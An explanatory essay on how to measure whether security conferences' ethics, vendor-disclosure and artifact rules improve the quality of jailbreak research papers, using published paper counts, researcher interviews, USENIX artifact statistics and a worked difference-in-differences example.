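A jailbreak paper can be good in some ways and bad in others, so quality is easier to study as several separate measures.

| Measure | Sign of a better paper | Sign of a better statement only |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The experiments give the attacker only the access the threat model allows | A paragraph on an attacker whom the experiments ignore |
| Vendor notice | The vendor got a report before publication | "We followed responsible disclosure", with no date or recipient |
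| Validated judge | People checked a sample of the judge's decisions, including the failures | The name of a well-known judge |
| Working artifacts | Other people can run the files | A link to incomplete files |
| Replication | An independent team gets a similar success rate | A promise that the results are reproducible |

A rule can improve the statements in papers without improving the research. Suppose two teams test a bookshop chain's chatbot, and both write that they considered the cost to the chain. One team considered it while planning and cut its requests from 5,000 to 1,000. The other sent all 5,000 and added the sentence on the night of the deadline. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone which team reduced its requests.

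Writing a statement can still improve the research if the authors start early enough. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* argues that listing the people affected also helps a team define a system's boundaries and its likely attackers. A team that lists the chain's other customers might realize that the jailbreak exposes their orders, and add that risk to its threat model. The argument is plausible, but the guide doesn't measure how often listing the people affected has this effect.

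Different rules also affect different measures of quality. A disclosure deadline gives authors a reason to email the vendor, but not to check that their judge scores jailbreaks correctly.

A rule can also improve the accepted papers without improving the submissions. Suppose 100 teams submit jailbreak papers, 40 of them have reported the jailbreak to the vendor, and the conference accepts 20 papers. If reviewers ignore whether teams reported, about 8 of the accepted papers will come from teams that did. If the conference rejects every paper from a team that did not report, all 20 will, even though the 100 teams behaved the same way in both cases.

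### How often authors discussed ethics in 2024

Two research groups examined papers from 2024, the last year before USENIX Security required an ethics section. Both covered the three security conferences compared here and a fourth, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, classified 1,154 papers by hand. Three researchers began with the same 30 papers to agree on the categories. Two of them then worked independently in batches of 30. After 460 papers, only one researcher classified each remaining paper. The lead author rechecked a random 10% of the total.

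Researchers who examined 1,154 papers found that 315 (27%) discussed ethics, 270 of them in a dedicated section. Most of the other 839 presented theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods. These papers reported no specific vulnerabilities and didn't study people, so it doesn't follow that 73% of authors neglected their duties.

Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 21% of the other 1,038 (calculated from the published counts). Most jailbreak papers would fall into the second group.

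Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, whereas Lent and colleagues found no reports of disclosure in 80 papers on language processing. The difference suggests that security researchers are more accustomed to telling vendors about flaws, but it doesn't show that conference rules are the reason. Security papers also attack commercial products more often. Neither study counted how many papers had a flaw to report, so the disclosure rate among those papers could be far above 22%.

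The team concluded that readers can rarely learn authors' deeper reasoning from a published paper, even one that discusses ethics. It found principles from the Menlo Report, a US framework for ethics in computing research, in 251 papers, although only 36 named the report. The most common principle was weighing harms against benefits, which appeared in 159 papers.

Hantke and colleagues used a keyword count instead. They took text from sections with a form of the word "ethic" in the heading, extracted typical terms such as "ethical concerns" and "institutional review", and counted every paper that contained at least one. In 2024, 22.3% of papers did:

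| Conference | Papers with ethics-related terms, 2024 |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 28.3% |
| IEEE S&P | 23.0% |
| NDSS | 20.7% |
| ACM CCS | 16.5% |

ACM CCS, which has the lowest share, also gave authors the least guidance on ethics that year, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues. The other three conferences gave detailed guidance. The difference is consistent with guidance working, but four conferences are too few to establish a pattern, and USENIX Security may simply publish more studies of people.

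The two groups examined nearly the same papers, but one found ethics discussions in 27% by reading them and the other in 22% by searching for keywords. If a researcher used the keyword count for 2024 and read a later year's papers by hand, ethics discussions could appear to rise by five points even if authors had changed nothing. The keyword count is also crude. A paper could count just for using the phrase "public interest" in passing, and a single mention of a review board counts as much as a full page of analysis.

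The older counts provide a rough test of whether rules matter. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. If these mentions had a large effect, each conference's count should have risen soon after. Hantke and colleagues found an overall increase from 2000 to 2024 but no clear pattern after those dates. The test is weak because a single sentence in a call is much milder than a mandatory section, and authors at one conference may have responded to another's rules.

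The count ends in 2024 because once USENIX required an ethics section, almost every paper it published would contain the keywords, regardless of how much its authors had thought about ethics.

### What researchers think the rules achieved

Hantke and colleagues also studied 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025, 12 messages from USENIX Security chairs and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. Two researchers coded the calls and messages separately and agreed 96.9% of the time. The group then interviewed 20 security researchers between April 2025 and January 2026, for an average of 71 minutes each. Ten were senior, including several former chairs, and ten were junior, mostly doctoral students.

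The interviewees named four kinds of goals for the ethics rules:

- preventing harm to people outside the research community
- raising awareness and building shared norms among security researchers
- guiding individual authors and reviewers
- protecting the reputation of conferences, and in extreme cases protecting organizers from legal liability

What counts as success depends on the goal. Rejecting a paper because its authors harmed people during the experiment may protect a conference's reputation, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. A conference that wants authors to think about ethics before they start has to look at how they plan their research. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned goals for the research community. The two who didn't were more sceptical about adding rules.

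More than half said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and now uses those thoughts as a starting point for later papers. This is the best evidence that the requirement changed how some researchers think about ethics, as well as the text of some papers.

Some researchers also seemed to be merely complying with the requirement. Two junior researchers said they had copied phrases from other papers or used a language model to write the section. One chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement, mainly because it was strictly enforced. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones.

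The interviews can't show how common either response is, and the sample was probably favourable to the rules. People who agree to talk about research ethics for an hour are likely to care about it more than most, and they may want to appear conscientious. Their admissions of copying are therefore harder to dismiss than their reports of careful reflection, which may be too optimistic. Hantke and colleagues also missed mid-career researchers who review papers but haven't chaired a committee, and researchers who had never published at these conferences, some of whom may have failed to because of the ethics rules.

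The group asked interviewees to rate possible improvements from 1 to 5. Outside ethics experts on the committees and teaching material for particular research methods both scored 4.60, while a badge for papers with especially thorough ethical reasoning scored 2.45. These scores probably overstate the support for the popular ideas, because the researchers told interviewees to ignore feasibility.

Some interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, which would make papers less likely to be rejected over a formality. But a checklist has the same weakness as a mandatory section, because authors can tick a box about their judge without having checked its decisions.

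Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their rules every year. One senior researcher said chairs run too many experiments "without evaluating them". Frequent changes also make the rules hard to study, because a requirement may disappear before there are enough papers to measure its effect.

### Artifact checks at USENIX Security

The clearest change in the published figures is in artifacts. A statistics page titled *USENIX Security* lists how many artifacts passed each of the conference's checks. Evaluators confirm that the files are public ("available"), work ("functional") and produce the paper's results ("reproduced").

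| Edition | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

The number of available artifacts almost tripled in 2025. That year, USENIX first required artifacts from all accepted papers to be submitted for the availability check, according to its *Call for AEC Members*, which recruited evaluators for that edition. The rule almost certainly caused most of the increase. Readers can now download files that many authors might otherwise not have shared.

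It is less clear whether the artifacts got better. The number of artifacts with reproduced results rose from 99 to 150, although that check stayed optional. Authors who already had to upload their files may have seen little extra work in applying for the other checks. But the number might have risen without the rule, as it had in 2023.

The share of available artifacts with reproduced results fell from 70% to 38%. This doesn't mean that their quality fell, because before 2025 only volunteers shared artifacts, and they were probably the most confident in their files. In the first cycle for 2026, 149 artifacts were available and 44 (30%) had reproduced results. The figures don't show how many of the others failed the check and how many were never submitted for it.

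Evaluators who reproduce a result don't check whether it supports the paper's claims. If a lenient judge counted failed jailbreaks as successes, an evaluator who runs the team's files will get the same inflated success rate, and the artifact will pass. Replication by an independent team is a stricter test, but Fang and colleagues' study of rebuilt attacks didn't compare papers written under different conference rules.

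The 2026 *Accepted Artifacts* page of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy uses the same three standards. If both conferences keep publishing these lists, researchers can at least compare their trends.

### How much decisions depend on chance

The acceptance rate for jailbreak papers is not a reliable measure of their quality. Conferences have room for only so many papers, so the rate could stay the same even if every submission improved. Decisions also depend partly on who happens to review a paper.

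In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Both could recognize many weak papers but often disagreed about which of the better ones to accept.

The experiment took place before researchers wrote jailbreak papers in large numbers. Reviews at security conferences may be more consistent or less, but there are signs of similar problems. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found randomness and subjectivity in reviews at leading security conferences. Hantke and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

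Chance is a bigger problem when there are few papers. Suppose the share of good jailbreak papers with a validated judge stays at half, and a conference in effect picks six good jailbreak papers at random each year, about the number of jailbreak titles at USENIX Security 2025. The share among the accepted papers would still have about a 39% chance of differing by at least 33 percentage points from one year to the next. A chair who had just introduced a rule on judges could easily conclude from such a change that the rule had worked or failed.

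### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough

Researchers couldn't measure a rule's effect by comparing the years before and after it, even with hundreds of papers, because too much else changed at the same time.

Submissions to the leading security conferences have more than doubled since 2020, according to Hantke and colleagues. The new authors may know less about the field's customs, so average quality could fall even if a rule helps everyone who reads it. Conferences also change several things at once. For 2025, USENIX introduced its ethics and open science requirements and reduced its submission cycles from three to two.

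After 2023, some vendors began to invite and pay for reports of certain jailbreaks, which gave authors a new reason to contact them. From 2024, the StrongREJECT benchmark made better judges easier to use. Notice to vendors and the quality of judges could therefore have improved without any action by the conferences.

Authors who don't want to tell the vendor about a jailbreak can also submit to a conference that doesn't require it. The stricter conference will then seem to have changed its authors' behaviour.

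The rejected papers would help researchers separate these explanations, but security conferences keep them confidential. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of the programme committee, is a rare account of them. The reviewer read 20 papers over two cycles, and the conference accepted two. According to the reviewer, many of the 20 reported previously unknown vulnerabilities but were rejected because they read more like technical write-ups than scientific papers. One reviewer's papers aren't a representative sample, but they show how much submissions can differ from the published programme.

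### An invented comparison of two conferences

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing a conference that introduced a rule with one that didn't. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose conference A starts to require vendor notice, while conference B has no such rule in either year:

| Papers whose authors told the vendor | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
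| Conference A, with the new rule | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Conference B, without the rule | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 15 points |

The rule may explain only 15 points of the 30-point rise in vendor notice at conference A. Vendor notice also rose by 15 points at conference B, perhaps because vendors made reporting easier. If conference A would have had the same increase without the rule, it would have reached 65%, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate the rule's effect by 15 points.

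The comparison assumes that, without the rule, submission quality would have changed by the same amount at both conferences, even if it started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, but the assumption is more believable if quality changed similarly at both for several years before the rule. They can't check this with only one earlier year of data.

The estimate is also imprecise. If each of the four percentages came from 100 papers, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 33 points, so the rule might have had no effect. With 400 papers for each percentage, the interval would narrow to 6 to 24 points. No security conference publishes close to 400 jailbreak papers a year, so a study that large would probably have to include all papers that report vulnerabilities.

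Counting more papers wouldn't correct the estimate if authors switch conferences because of the rule. Suppose each conference in the example would normally receive 100 papers, with 50 teams at A and 30 at B having told the vendor. Because of the rule, 20 teams that told nobody move from A to B. The share of teams that told the vendor then rises from 50% to 62.5% at A (50 of 80) and falls from 30% to 25% at B (30 of 120). The method would give an effect of 17.5 percentage points, even though no team contacted the vendor because of the rule.

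The comparison can also underestimate a rule's effect if the rule influences authors who submit elsewhere. A team might notify the vendor because it plans to submit to conference A, then send the rejected paper to conference B, which would raise vendor notice at both. This is plausible in computer security because, as a researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues pointed out, the leading conferences receive the same papers and use the same reviewers. ACM CCS 2026 also refers its authors to the USENIX Security 2026 policy.

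A machine learning conference would be less exposed to this influence, but its authors differ more from those at USENIX Security. Researchers could compare USENIX Security with one conference of each kind and see whether the results agree.

### USENIX Security 2027 as a test in the other direction

USENIX's changes for 2027 could show what happens when a conference relaxes its rules, whereas most studies look at what happens when it introduces them. USENIX made its ethics appendix voluntary and dropped the separate deadline for telling vendors. If the 2026 rules improved how authors behaved, some of that improvement might now disappear.

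The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy would be a useful comparison for vendor notice, because its disclosure rule is the same for 2026 and 2027. Researchers could compare the change at each conference, as in the invented example, and look at ethics appendices separately:

| Change at USENIX Security, relative to the comparison | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer appendices, but as much vendor notice | The 2026 rules mainly produced statements |
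| Fewer appendices and less vendor notice | The 2026 rules had affected what authors did |
| Little change in either | Authors kept their habits, or encouragement works almost as well as a requirement |

The last result would be especially hard to interpret. Some authors may have learned to think about ethics because of the earlier requirement and kept doing so after it was removed. Others may be resubmitting papers that USENIX rejected in 2026, with the old appendix still attached. A study of a rule's removal could therefore miss the rule's lasting effects, at least in the first year.

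To measure how often teams notify vendors, researchers would also need something other than a count of the papers that mention it. Without a required ethics section, a team might notify the vendor and leave this out of the paper. The number of reported disclosures would then fall even if teams notified vendors as often as before. A survey of authors at both conferences would help, and vendors could confirm some of the answers.

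Artifact sharing provides a further check, because USENIX still requires the open science appendix in 2027, so sharing should change much less than ethics statements. If both fell sharply, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a different mix of authors or papers. The check is imperfect because USENIX also gave authors three extra days to upload their files.

The first accepted papers will appear after the deadline for final versions on January 14, 2027, and the second cycle's papers on August 11. The accepted papers can't show what happened among all submissions, but the chairs have that information. For the 2026 edition, USENIX linked its submission site to a "between-cycle transparency report" on how the chairs make decisions. The chairs could publish a similar report for 2027 with the number of submissions that had an ethics appendix and the number that reviewers flagged,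 without identifying authors.
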